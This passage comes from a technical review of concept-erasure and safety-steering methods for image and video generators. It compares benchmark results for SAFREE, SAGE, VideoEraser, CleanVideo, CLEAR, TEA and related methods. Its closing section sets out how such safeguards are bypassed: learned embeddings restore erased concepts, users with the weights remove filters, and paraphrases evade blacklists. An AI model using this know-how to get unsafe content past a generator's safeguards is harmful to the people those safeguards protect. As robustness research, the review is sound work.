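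CALM hardly degraded the images generated from ordinary captions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID rose from 24.53 to 24.68 and the CLIP score fell from 0.312 to 0.309. The method was motivated by the need to spare harmless concepts that are close to unsafe ones, such as surgery and boxing, but the evidence that it does so consists of embedding measurements and selected pictures. The evidence that CALM suppresses nudity is stronger.

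### What SAGE achieves without the rest of InGuard

*InGuard* (September 2026) measures disturbance in finished pictures from five current generators. It tests an embedding edit called SAGE and a complete safety system that includes it. The test set has 10,000 prompts about nudity, gore and five protected cartoon characters, along with harmless prompts, some deliberately close to the boundary.

SAGE builds on SAFREE by adding a classifier that rates a prompt's risks from the average of its token embeddings. SAGE edits only the prompts that the classifier flags and removes only the concepts it detects. To test a word, SAGE replaces it and encodes the whole prompt again, which also removes the word's influence on the other tokens' embeddings. As in SAFREE, the ratio $r_i$ compares the resulting distance from the concept subspace with the average for the other words.

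SAFREE either edits a token fully or leaves it alone. SAGE mixes the original embedding $p_i$ with the cleaned one $\hat p_i$:

$$\tilde p_i=(1-\gamma_i)\,p_i+\gamma_i\,\hat p_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{r_i-(1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the threshold, and $\tau$ controls how gradually the edit takes effect, with different values above and below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.01 and $\tau$ is 0.005 above it and 0.02 below it. A word with a ratio of 1.02 then gets 88% of the edit, and a word with a ratio of 1.00 gets 38%. This avoids a sudden jump at the threshold, but in a flagged prompt it also changes words that SAFREE would have left alone.

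SAGE also reverses the order of SAFREE's two projections and removes the concept last. In the earlier example, SAFREE's order leaves the token "bleeding" with 1.44 of its original 4 units of the concept. The reverse order leaves none in the cleaned embedding, although the mixing then restores a little if $\gamma_i$ is below 1.

| Generator | Unsafe results made safe: SAFREE | SAGE | Harmless results altered: SAFREE | SAGE |
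| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE beats SAFREE on both measures for every generator, but it still failed on about a third of the unsafe results in the best case and 70% in the worst. A success here means only that the picture became safe, whether or not the rest of the request was preserved. In some examples, a gory scene turned into a medical one.

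The complete system adds two ways of blocking a request. The prompt classifier rejects the most explicit prompts outright, and a detector checks the picture roughly halfway through denoising. For this check, the system estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one $z_t$ and the velocity $v$ that the generator has just predicted:

$$\hat x_0=z_t-t\,v$$

This needs no extra pass through the generator, and if the detector finds a problem, the system skips the remaining steps.

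| Generator | Safe without safeguard | Safe with SAGE alone (estimate) | Safe with full system | Benign disturbance, full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 83% | 98.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 76% | 98.8% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 60% | 97.9% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 85% | 98.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 75% | 98.2% | 3.1% |

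The estimates for SAGE alone combine its success rate with the share of unsafe results that the classifier catches, and assume that SAGE never makes a safe picture unsafe. By this estimate, the embedding edit would raise safety on HunyuanImage-2.1 from 44% to about 60%, and blocking would add the rest of the increase to 98%.

The percentages in the two tables have different denominators. SAGE's success rate covers only flagged prompts whose original picture was unsafe. The system's safety rate covers all 10,000 requests, about half of which were safe to begin with. Blocked requests count as safe, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%.

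The disturbance rates also have different denominators. SAGE's rate is a share of the harmless requests that the classifier flagged by mistake, while the system's rate is a share of all harmless requests. The classifier wrongly flags 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, so multiplying by SAGE's disturbance rates suggests that its edits alter fewer than 0.4% of all harmless requests on any of the five generators. Most of the system's disturbance must therefore come from blocking. A conventional pair of filters, one for the prompt and one for the finished picture, reached almost the same safety but disturbed 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests.

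Both disturbance rates leave out prompts that count as risky but gave a harmless picture without any safeguard. This group is large, since the classifier flags between 35% and 47% of all requests that would have produced a safe picture. Its labels treat a war scene without blood as risky, but a picture counts as gory only if it shows blood, a corpse or something similar. InGuard may therefore edit a bloodless battle scene, and on Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U it blocks such prompts outright, but neither raises the reported disturbance. Park and colleagues found these neighbouring requests the hardest to separate from unsafe ones. InGuard's low disturbance rates therefore support premise 3 only for requests that are harmless in both wording and result.

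### Concepts that return unasked

Premise 4 fails if a generator adds unwanted content that isn't in the prompt. The same benchmark gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The five generators produced gory pictures from prompts labelled free of gore 0.4% to 3.2% of the time, and pornographic pictures from prompts labelled free of pornography 0.1% to 0.5% of the time. The vision-language model that judged the pictures may have misclassified some of them. Others may come from prompts such as a fight scene with no mention of injury, which can easily turn bloody.

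Xiong and colleagues call this problem latent concept persistence. In their example, an edit removes "trees" from the text embedding, but "road" remains. The generator has learned that roads often have trees beside them, so it still produces trees.

Semantic Surgery's image detector is part of a feedback loop meant to correct this. If the detector finds a listed concept in the finished picture, the method adds it to the concepts it found in the prompt and subtracts their joint vector from the original embedding for the second attempt:

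$$e_{\text{final}}=e-\hat\rho^{*}\,\Delta e^{*}$$

The method multiplies the detector's confidence by a factor of at most 1, then sets the strength $\hat\rho^{*}$ to the highest score among these concepts, whether from the text or from the detector.

Suppose the first number in an embedding measures trees and the second measures roads. A prompt that mentions only a road is $(0,5)$, and the vector for trees is $(3,0)$. If the detector is 90% confident and the factor is 0.8, the strength is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and subtracting 0.72 times the tree vector gives $(-2.16,5)$. The prompt had no trees to remove, so the edit helps only if a negative value for trees makes the generator draw fewer of them. Xiong and colleagues prove that the correction can reduce the risk, but they assume that the subtraction points in a direction that lowers it. Their bound also contains a term that grows with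 the square of the strength, so it doesn't guarantee that a strong correction reduces the risk.

Only part of the loop's benefit in the object tests comes from correcting persistence. The loop also helps when the text score misses a phrase such as "a sleek jetliner" and the picture shows an airplane because the prompt asked for one. The text score rarely misses an object that the prompt names, so the 4.0% failure rate for simple prompts without the loop is probably closer to the rate of true persistence. The 4.0% may still include cases in which the subtraction left traces of the word in other tokens.

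The loop also makes the edit less local. With the loop, erasing airplanes did not change the average accuracy on the other nine objects, which stayed at 89.11%, but erasing automobiles lowered it from 87.56% to 79.78%. Those nine include trucks, and a detector that misclassifies a truck as a car triggers an edit on a harmless request. If trucks accounted for the whole loss, their accuracy would have fallen by 70 percentage points.

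### Steering the text, the image or both

If a generator adds unsafe content by itself, it may help to change its inner activations as well as the text. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared these options in March 2026 with a method called Conditioned Activation Transport. They had a language model write 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika. A small network $T$ learns to turn the average activation $\bar z$ for an unsafe prompt into that for its safe partner. During generation, the method adds the same shift to every token's activation $z$:

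$$z'=z+\alpha\,C(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z)-\bar z\big)$$

The gate $C$ is 1 if the activation looks unsafe and 0 otherwise, although some settings keep it at 1 all the time. The method edits activations, but changing the later layers of the text encoder is close to editing its output. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures generated from about 230 unsafe prompts held out of training.

| Steered part | Z-Image | Infinity |
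| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Text encoder | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Image backbone | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| Both | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Steering both parts works best only on Infinity, though Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that it works best in general. On Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone left about 5 unsafe pictures, compared with 16 when both parts were steered, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions was almost the same. Premise 4 therefore looks fairly plausible for Z-Image. On Infinity, steering the text encoder alone hardly helped, but the test may understate its effect, because the single-part runs reused the strength and gate that had worked best for both parts together.

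The experiments give mixed support for another claim they were meant to establish, that simple directions cannot remove unsafe content without spoiling harmless pictures. On Infinity, adding a plain difference-of-means vector left 12.2% of pictures unsafe, compared with 4.8% for the trained network at the same CLIP score. On Z-Image, the rates were closer, at 9.6% and 7.0%, and the plain vector had a slightly higher CLIP score.

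In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three positions for steering FLUX.1-dev. They trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between activations for safe and unsafe prompts, then steered at one position at a time, generating ten images for each I2P prompt.

| Position | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture | FID |
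| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.7% | 54.0% | – |
| Text encoder | 20.5% | 56.0% | 1.4 |
| Blocks with separate text and image weights | 18.9% | 54.3% | 6.4 |
| Blocks with shared weights | 24.4% | 60.1% | 11.9 |

Steering the text encoder disturbed the pictures least, which favours edits close to the conditioning embedding. It reduced the share of pictures that were unsafe, but slightly increased the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture. None of the three positions lowered this second rate, so these edits offered no extra protection when a user could generate ten pictures from a prompt. The complete method, SafeDIG, ranks possible positions and types of edit before training and uses the most promising combination. It lowered the share of unsafe pictures to 11.5% and the share of prompts that produced at least one to 38.0%.

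In the same tests, SAFREE raised the share of unsafe pictures from 24.7% to 30.1% on FLUX.1-dev but lowered it from 45.7% to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Park and colleagues saw almost no benefit from SAFREE on FLUX.1, but on FLUX.2-klein it made more than half of the unsafe results safe. Each group adapted SAFREE to these generators itself, so some of the differences may come from the implementation. Even so, an embedding edit's success on one generator is weak evidence that it will work on another.

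### Embedding edits on top of weight edits

Combining an embedding edit with a weight edit can work less well than the weight edit alone, because the weight edit may change which directions in the embedding space lead to the unwanted content. Suppose the original generator draws nudity in response to the first number in an embedding. After the weight edit, it no longer responds to that number but still responds to the second. Projecting out the first number turns $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$, leaving unchanged the number that still leads to nudity.

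*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after a weight edit called DUO, which trains the generator on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. The researchers added SAFREE to four strengths of DUO, first with its usual phrases and then with an embedding learned from unsafe pictures. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a safe picture.

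| Weight edit | Violence: DUO alone | With SAFREE | With learned embedding | Nudity: DUO alone | With SAFREE | With learned embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest | 60.7% | 54.0% | 74.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| Strong | 75.3% | 78.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| Weak | 61.3% | 79.3% | 94.7% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 95.8% |
| Weakest | 18.7% | 57.3% | 83.3% | 44.2% | 56.8% | 94.7% |

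The word "ineffective" in the title is too strong. SAFREE with its usual phrases improved the result in five of the eight settings and made it worse in three. It helped most after the weakest edit, where the link between words and pictures was probably still mostly intact. The learned embedding improved the result in all eight settings, which supports the explanation that the phrases pointed in the wrong direction.

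In every setting, however, the learned embedding moved the pictures further from those of the original model than SAFREE's phrases did. Some of this change is the removal of the unsafe content itself, but the LPIPS measure doesn't show how much. The researchers also used the embedding learned on one edited model to protect the other three, and 97% to 99% of the nudity prompts then gave safe pictures. The four models therefore seem to share much of what remains of the concept. All four come from one generator and one type of weight edit, so an operator who combines weight and embedding edits on another model would have to test the combination there.

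## Embedding edits in video generators

A text-to-video generator receives the same kind of conditioning embedding as an image generator, so the same mathematics for editing embeddings applies. AnimateDiff, for example, is Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra layers that coordinate the frames. One embedding conditions the whole clip, so an edit that broadens a man's smile can do so in every frame without anyone marking his face in each one.

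Timing is harder to control. The edit strength can change between denoising steps, but each step refines all the frames together, so raising the strength during denoising doesn't make a smile grow during the clip. If the prompt asks for a man who starts to smile after two seconds, a strong smile vector may well make him smile from the first frame. In AnimateDiff, a developer could in principle give each frame its own edited embedding, but neighbouring frames might then no longer match. CogVideoX uses joint attention, with one set of text tokens shared by all frames, so it doesn't allow separate edits for each frame.

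### Style, expression and motion

Ekin and Gandelsman applied their steering vectors to Wan 2.1, a video generator from Alibaba. Their example clips show a cartoon style and a facial expression at different strengths. The evidence for video is thin, since all 198 of their test prompts are for still images.

They could not run their automatic search for a safe range of strengths, because they know of no similarity measure for video as good as DreamSim is for pictures. Averaging DreamSim over the frames can miss flicker. If one edit moves each of four frames by 0.10 and another moves them by 0, 0.20, 0 and 0.20, the average is 0.10 for both, but the second clip flickers. The average can also rise when nothing has gone wrong. If an edit makes a man walk slightly faster, for example, frames with the same number show different moments. The search would also take a lot of compute, because it would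 have to generate about 14 clips per prompt. For now, the user has to choose the strength by eye.

These examples change appearance but not movement. The same method should in principle give a vector for speed, from pairs such as "a person walking slowly" and "a person walking quickly". Yu and colleagues made a walking girl run in still images by swapping the verb's embedding, and such a swap should also change the movement in a video.

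Textual inversion could likewise learn a token for a gesture from example clips, since it only needs the generator's prediction error. The token would probably also encode who is moving and where. Cheng and colleagues had this problem with their angle token until they added an earlier step that learned a separate token for the object. Using clips of different people making the same gesture would help, for the same reason that balanced prompt pairs help with steering vectors. Even a token that encoded only the gesture would not let the user set when the gesture begins.

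### SAFREE on ZeroScope and CogVideoX

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on two video generators with 296 prompts from SafeSora, a collection of harmful video requests. GPT-4o classified each clip as safe or unsafe based on 16 of its frames. The table shows the share of unsafe clips. The number of prompts per category and the totals were calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Prompts | ZeroScope | With SAFREE | CogVideoX-5B | With SAFREE |
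| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | 166 | 71.7% | 50.6% | 80.1% | 59.0% |
| Terrorism | 25 | 76.0% | 52.0% | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| Racism | 45 | 73.3% | 57.8% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
| Sexual content | 33 | 51.5% | 18.2% | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| Animal abuse | 27 | 66.7% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 48.1% |
| All | 296 | 69.6% | 47.0% | 79.4% | 55.4% |

SAFREE helped in every category, most with sexual content, but about half the clips were still unsafe. For racism on CogVideoX, the number of unsafe clips fell only from 33 to 29. This fits the earlier suspicion that embedding edits work better on things with a definite appearance than on meanings that depend on context. The test contains only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure SAFREE's effect on harmless ones.

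### VideoEraser's two steps

*VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) combines an embedding edit with a change to guidance, and neither step trains any weights. The embedding edit follows SAFREE but selects tokens differently. Like SAGE, it re-encodes the prompt for each token it tests, here with that token masked. It edits the token if masking it moves the prompt's average embedding at least 1% further from the unwanted concept.

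VideoEraser then applies SAFREE's two projections, but in its printed formula the second one uses only the line through the prompt's average embedding $\bar p$:

$$p_i'=\frac{\bar p\cdot(I-P_C)\,p_i}{\|\bar p\|^2}\;\bar p$$

Every edited token therefore becomes a multiple of the same vector. In the earlier example "man bleeding snow", the average is $(2.67,3,0)$, and the edit turns "bleeding" from $(5,0,0)$ into $(0.79,0.89,0)$. This leaves 0.64 of the original 4 units of the concept, compared with 1.44 under SAFREE, but it also removes everything else that set the token apart from the rest of the prompt.

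The second step pushes each noise prediction away from the concept. If $\epsilon_\emptyset$, $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_c$ are the predictions for the empty prompt, the edited prompt and the concept, the generator uses

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\emptyset+s\,\big[(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\emptyset)-\mu\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\emptyset)\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ grows during denoising, which protects the layout, and is the same for all frames, which should reduce flicker. If the prompt and the concept give the same prediction and $\mu$ is 1, the bracket is zero and the clip comes out neutral. As printed, however, $\mu$ is proportional to the average difference between $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_c$, so it is zero when the two are identical. This is probably rare, because the formula multiplies the difference by 1,000, so a difference of 0.001 already gives a weight of 1 at the end of denoising.

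The main tests used AnimateDiff. The table shows how often a detector recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised other concepts of the same type when the prompt asked for them.

| Type | Erased: no edit | SAFREE | VideoEraser | Others: no edit | SAFREE | VideoEraser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 77.4% | 45.0% | 3.5% | 71.8% | 44.6% | 60.1% |
| Artists' styles | 93.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
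| Celebrities | 59.6% | 51.8% | 5.0% | 63.3% | 44.9% | 48.3% |

VideoEraser removes objects and faces well but styles only partly. Part of the 55% may come from the test, because GPT-4o had to choose one of five artists even for a clip in no particular style. On SafeSora prompts, GPT-4o's average toxicity score fell from 72.9 to 37.9 with VideoEraser and to 48.9 with SAFREE. Generation took 1.4 times as long.

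Xu and colleagues also ran each step alone, which shows that little of the result comes from the embedding. The last column gives the attack success rate on one set of adversarial nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell.

| Steps applied | Erased concept | Other concepts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 73.9% | 73.6% | 92.6% |
| Embedding edit only | 48.4% | 49.7% | 61.1% |
| Noise guidance only | 11.9% | 60.2% | 35.8% |
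| Both | 3.9% | 58.7% | 26.3% |

On its own, the embedding edit was barely selective: it made the erased concept 34% rarer and the other concepts 32% rarer. SAFREE shows the same pattern for objects in the previous table, with drops of 42% and 38%. These results are some of the strongest evidence against premise 3, that removing a concept leaves the rest of the request intact. The likely cause is the selection rule, which can pick out a word in "a video of a golf ball" even when the operator wants to erase churches. If the prompt has only one noun, editing it leaves the generator little other information about what to show.

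Adding the embedding edit to the noise guidance looks much better, since it reduced the erased concept from 11.9% to 3.9% and lowered the other concepts by only 1.4 points. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the damage the edit does alone, unless both steps spoil mostly the same clips. Quality scores would not reveal the damage, because a good-looking clip of the wrong thing still scores well. The aesthetic score was 87.5 with and without the embedding edit.

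### Deciding where and when to intervene

In *CleanVideo*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed rules of this kind work poorly for video because an unwanted object takes shape gradually during denoising, fills only part of the picture and changes position between frames. Such a rule may miss the object or damage its surroundings.

The objection is partly right in that an embedding edit cannot react to the clip as it forms. But the edit's effect still varies across the clip, because attention directs each token's influence to matching positions. Editing the token for a truck should mostly affect the frames and regions where a truck would appear.

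CleanVideo adds small modules to the generator's transformer blocks and trains only these, so it is an activation edit with new weights, while the original weights stay frozen. Each module changes the activation $h$ of a video token within a small subspace:

$$h'=h+R^{\top}\big(g\odot(Ah+b-Rh)\big)$$

The rows of $R$ span the subspace, $Rh$ is the current content there, and $Ah+b$ is a learned replacement, such as "clothed" in place of "naked". The gate $g$ is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. One is computed from the video token and the prompt together, one from the denoising step, and one from the prompt alone. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the gate is about 0.08 and almost nothing changes.

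The next table shows nudity rates. T2VUnlearning is a weight edit that fine-tunes the generator.

| Method | What it trains | SafeSora: CogVideoX-2B | SafeSora: CogVideoX-5B | SafeSora: HunyuanVideo | Ring-A-Bell: HunyuanVideo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 20.3% | 20.4% | 26.8% | 61.6% |
| SAFREE | nothing | 17.1% | 6.8% | 15.2% | 55.3% |
| VideoEraser | nothing | 10.8% | 7.7% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
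| T2VUnlearning | generator | 7.5% | 3.6% | 17.8% | 37.3% |
| CleanVideo | added modules | 1.7% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% |

CleanVideo performs best throughout, by a wide margin on the adversarial prompts. To measure the gate's contribution, Liao and colleagues removed it and tested HunyuanVideo again. The nudity rate rose from 7.5% to 14.2%, about the same as VideoEraser's, so reacting to the clip helps to remove the concept. There is much less evidence that it spares other content. Without the gate, the score for drawing the right objects fell only from 96.2 to 95.8, but it fell to 88.5 when they kept the gate and dropped the part of the training objective that protects harmless prompts.

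On CogVideoX-2B, CleanVideo lowered detections of the target objects from 83.8% to 1.4% of frames, while recognition of other objects fell from 73.7% to 71.6%. Liao and colleagues list recognition of other objects at 44.5% under SAFREE and 60.1% under VideoEraser. Both figures match Xu and colleagues' results on AnimateDiff almost exactly, so they may not be independent measurements.

Averages over frames can also hide brief reappearances of the erased object. Across the three generators, between 8% and 17% of CleanVideo's clips had the erased object in at least one frame. For a safety control, this per-clip rate is more relevant than the frame average, since one explicit frame is enough to make a clip unacceptable.

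Erasing five objects at once was much harder for VideoEraser. The objects still appeared in 62.4% of its frames, compared with 44.5% for SAFREE and 4.0% for CleanVideo. VideoEraser averages the unwanted concept into a single embedding, and the average of a church, a chainsaw and a French horn probably represents none of them well. SAFREE instead keeps a separate vector for each object.

Liao and colleagues also warn that fixed interventions can cause blurring and jitter. Measurements by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, support only the warning about blurring. When they used SAFREE to erase objects from Wan2.2-5B, the image quality score fell from 0.691 to 0.630, but motion smoothness stayed at 0.989. An unchanging embedding shouldn't make neighbouring frames differ, so it makes sense that the edit adds little jitter.

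### Choosing a layer of the text encoder

Xie and colleagues raise a different objection, that a concept is easier to separate from everything else at some layers of the T5 text encoder than at others. Their method, CLEAR, therefore edits the text representation before it becomes the conditioning embedding. It trains a sparse autoencoder for each concept, which takes about two hours on one H100, and leaves the encoder and the video generator frozen.

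During training, CLEAR also searches for the best of the encoder's 24 layers. It then subtracts the features specific to the concept from the activation at that layer:

$$h'=h-\gamma\,W_{\text{dec}}(f\odot m),\qquad m_i=1-\frac{f_i^{\text{neg}}}{\max_k f_k^{\text{neg}}}$$

Here $f$ holds the autoencoder's features for the current prompt, $f^{\text{neg}}$ their activity on comparison prompts without the concept, $W_{\text{dec}}$ the decoder's weights and $\gamma$ the edit strength. A feature gets a weight near 0 if it is strongly active on the comparison prompts, and a weight of 1 if it is inactive on them. So if none of the comparison prompts mentions snow, a feature for snow also gets a weight of 1, and CLEAR removes snow along with the concept.

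The claim about depth holds only in a weak form for nudity. Simple classifiers separated prompts with and without nudity at every layer, with an error of 4.5% at the first layer, 0.5% at the last and 0.4% at the best layers. The last layer, whose output supplies the conditioning embedding, is therefore almost as good as any other for detecting nudity, which supports premise 2 in this case.

CLEAR's edits at the even-numbered layers from 2 to 16 cut nudity from 67.3% of frames to between 1.5% and 11.2%, but they also lowered the clips' similarity to the prompt from 0.231 to 0.11 or less. At layers 18 to 22, similarity stayed between 0.16 and 0.19, but nudity remained in 13% to 33% of frames. The choice of layer seems to be a trade-off between removing nudity completely and preserving the rest of what the prompt describes.

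In the comparison on Wan2.2-5B, Xie and colleagues also tested a plain steering vector in place of the autoencoder. The vector is the mean difference between activations for prompts with and without nudity. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable here because the original prompts describe the erased content.

| Method | Frames with nudity | Similarity to prompt | Frames with erased object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
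| None | 67.3% | 0.231 | 61.8% |
| Negative prompt | 55.5% | 0.237 | 54.3% |
| SAFREE | 48.7% | 0.217 | 28.1% |
| T2VUnlearning | 18.6% | 0.217 | 24.5% |
| Steering vector in the encoder | 24.5% | 0.199 | – |
| CLEAR | 11.1% | 0.175 | 12.8% |

CLEAR removes the most nudity but also departs furthest from the prompt. T2VUnlearning, which changes the generator's weights, comes fairly close on nudity with much less loss of similarity. Xie and colleagues conclude from the steering vector's 24.5% that precise removal requires a sparse autoencoder, but their test of edit strengths casts doubt on this. When they lowered CLEAR's strength from 10 to 8, nudity rose to 28.4% and similarity to 0.194, so the plain steering vector did better on both. CLEAR's advantage at full strength may come mostly from the stronger edit rather than the autoencoder.

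## Embeddings as a way around filters

Premise 5 was that users cannot replace the edited embedding with one of their own. This depends mostly on who runs the generator and which inputs they accept.

### Three levels of access

Premise 5 holds if a hosted service accepts only text. The operator runs the text encoder, edits its output and passes the result to the generator, so users can reach only embeddings that some text produces, and all of them go through the edit. Users can still look for text that the safeguards miss. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *TEA* that paraphrased prompts easily get past keyword blacklists.

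A service could also let users upload vectors, either learned tokens or finished conditioning embeddings. A learned token from textual inversion enters before the text encoder, so the operator's embedding edit still applies, but a text filter can check only the token's placeholder word. A finished conditioning embedding bypasses the text encoder and any safeguard in its weights. The operator can still project the supplied vectors or compute a presence score, since both need only vectors. SAGE and VideoEraser test each word by changing the prompt and encoding it again, which they couldn't do without a prompt.

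Anyone who has the model's weights can run it without the text filter, the embedding edit or the image checker. Only edits merged into the weights remain, until someone restores the original weights or retrains the model.

| Safeguard | Text only | Service accepts vectors | User has the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that reads the prompt | works | cannot inspect vectors | user can remove it |
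| Embedding edit | works | works if the operator applies it to supplied vectors | user can remove it |
| Weight edit in the text encoder | works | works for learned tokens only | stays until replaced or retrained |
| Weight edit in the generator | works | works | stays until replaced or retrained |
| Image checker | works | works | user can remove it |

"Works" means only that the safeguard still operates; it may still let some unsafe pictures through. An image checker has the advantage of examining the resulting picture, regardless of how the request arrived.

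### What learned embeddings recover

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao et al., 2025) measured how far learned embeddings weaken concept erasure. It tested three weight edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE; ESD, which fine-tunes the generator away from a concept's name; and Receler, which includes adversarial prompts in its training. Each edit erased ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, one at a time. The table shows how often a detector still found the erased object.

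| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embeddings, without access to the edited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embeddings, with access to the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

The unedited model drew the object for 96.1% of ordinary prompts, so embeddings learned with access to the edited weights almost completely undid ESD and UCE. Embeddings learned without access did no better than adversarial text. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but it isn't dependable. In a variant of the test without access, the rates rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, while Receler's barely changed.

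The result for UCE applies directly to embedding edits, because in Stable Diffusion 1.4 UCE is equivalent to multiplying every token embedding by one fixed matrix. An operator who applied that matrix as an embedding edit and accepted learned tokens would get the same pictures, and so the same 90.4%.

These rates may overstate how much of each concept survived. Each embedding is learned from pictures of the object, and the optimisation can use anything the generator can still draw. A generator that had lost the concept of a car but kept that of a truck might still produce an image that a detector classifies as a car.

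Weng and colleagues also tested generation with an empty prompt, starting from noise computed from a picture of the object, as in photo editing. An embedding edit would have nothing to remove from an empty prompt. With access to the edited model, the object returned in more than 92% of pictures for all three weight edits. Their defence, IRECE, uses attention maps to find the object partway through denoising and replaces that region with fresh noise. It cut the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. They report these reductions for generation that starts from noise computed from a picture, not for learned embeddings.

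### Erasure as an input filter

Weng and colleagues conclude that the weight edits mainly break the link between words and pictures and leave the concept in the generator. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that many edits act as an input filter, blocking a small region of embedding space around the concept's name and leaving other routes to the concept open.

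They looked for embeddings at different distances from "Van Gogh" that still produced the painter's style. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, they found such embeddings over a wide range of distances. After ESD had erased the style, distant embeddings still produced it. The evidence is a set of example pictures for one artist, but it fits well with the high rates for ESD and UCE in *M-ErasureBench*. Receler fits less well, because it kept the object out of 44% of pictures even when the embeddings came from the edited model itself. Its training on adversarial prompts probably blocks a larger region of the embedding space.

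If erasure works as an input filter, a test on a fixed list of prompts can be misleading. Let $G(p)$ be the picture for input $p$, $U$ the set of unsafe pictures and $C$ a list of prompts. Pham and colleagues call the usual measure conditional safety:

$$S=\max_{p\in C}\Pr\big(G(p)\in U\big)$$

A low $S$ guarantees nothing about inputs outside $C$. Their alternative, unconditional safety, is the lowest input complexity at which some input becomes dangerous:

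$$L^*=\min\Big\{L:\ \max_{p\in D_L}\Pr\big(G(p)\in U\big)>\epsilon\Big\}$$

$D_L$ contains the inputs of complexity $L$, where $L$ can be the length of a text or the precision of a vector. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If no vector with three possible values per number gives an unsafe picture more than 10% of the time, but one with four does, then $L^*$ is 4, and a higher value would be better.

To improve unconditional safety, Pham and colleagues use a task vector, the change in a model's weights that results from fine-tuning. They fine-tune a copy of the generator to produce only the unwanted concept, without any prompt, and subtract the change from the original weights $\theta$:

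$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{concept}}-\theta)$$

Since the fine-tuning used no prompt, the edit does not depend on a particular wording. The researchers tested this by erasing the digit zero from a small generator of handwritten digits whose "prompt" was a vector of eight numbers. They could search a whole grid of inputs; five values per number, for example, gives $5^8$, or 390,625 inputs. Subtracting the task vector lowered the chance of a zero even for the input most likely to produce one. Fine-tuning the model to draw other digits when asked for a zero left some inputs that still produced zeros with high probability.

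Such a search is impossible for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose conditioning embedding has 59,136 numbers. The strength $\alpha$ is also hard to choose, because too large a value damages other pictures. Pham and colleagues choose it using a varied collection of embeddings that all produce the concept, which is more reliable than using a single prompt but still not guaranteed to work.

### Making unsafe prompts look harmless to the generator

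In their method, also called TEA, Farashah and colleagues edit the weights of the text encoder and leave the generator unchanged. For nudity, they use 250 pairs of prompts, each describing an unsafe scene and a similar scene with clothed people. They train a small network, the discriminator, to classify token embeddings by the kind of prompt they came from. They train the encoder to prevent this, while a second training objective keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to the originals. Training takes about five seconds.

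The paper justifies the method with a bound on how often unsafe prompts produce the concept:

$$R_{\text{unsafe}}\le R_{\text{harmless}}+\tfrac12\,d$$

Here $R$ is the rate at which each kind of prompt produces the concept, and $d$ is twice the largest difference in flagging rate between the two kinds of embedding that any classifier from a given class can achieve. If the best classifier flags 60% of unsafe prompts and 50% of harmless ones, $d$ is 0.2. If harmless prompts then produce nudity 1% of the time, unsafe ones produce it at most 11% of the time.

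The bound limits only an average over a distribution of prompts, so a single adversarial prompt can far exceed it. The bound also requires the class of classifiers to include ones that match the generator's own response to embeddings, and a small discriminator is not guaranteed to find every difference the generator can use.

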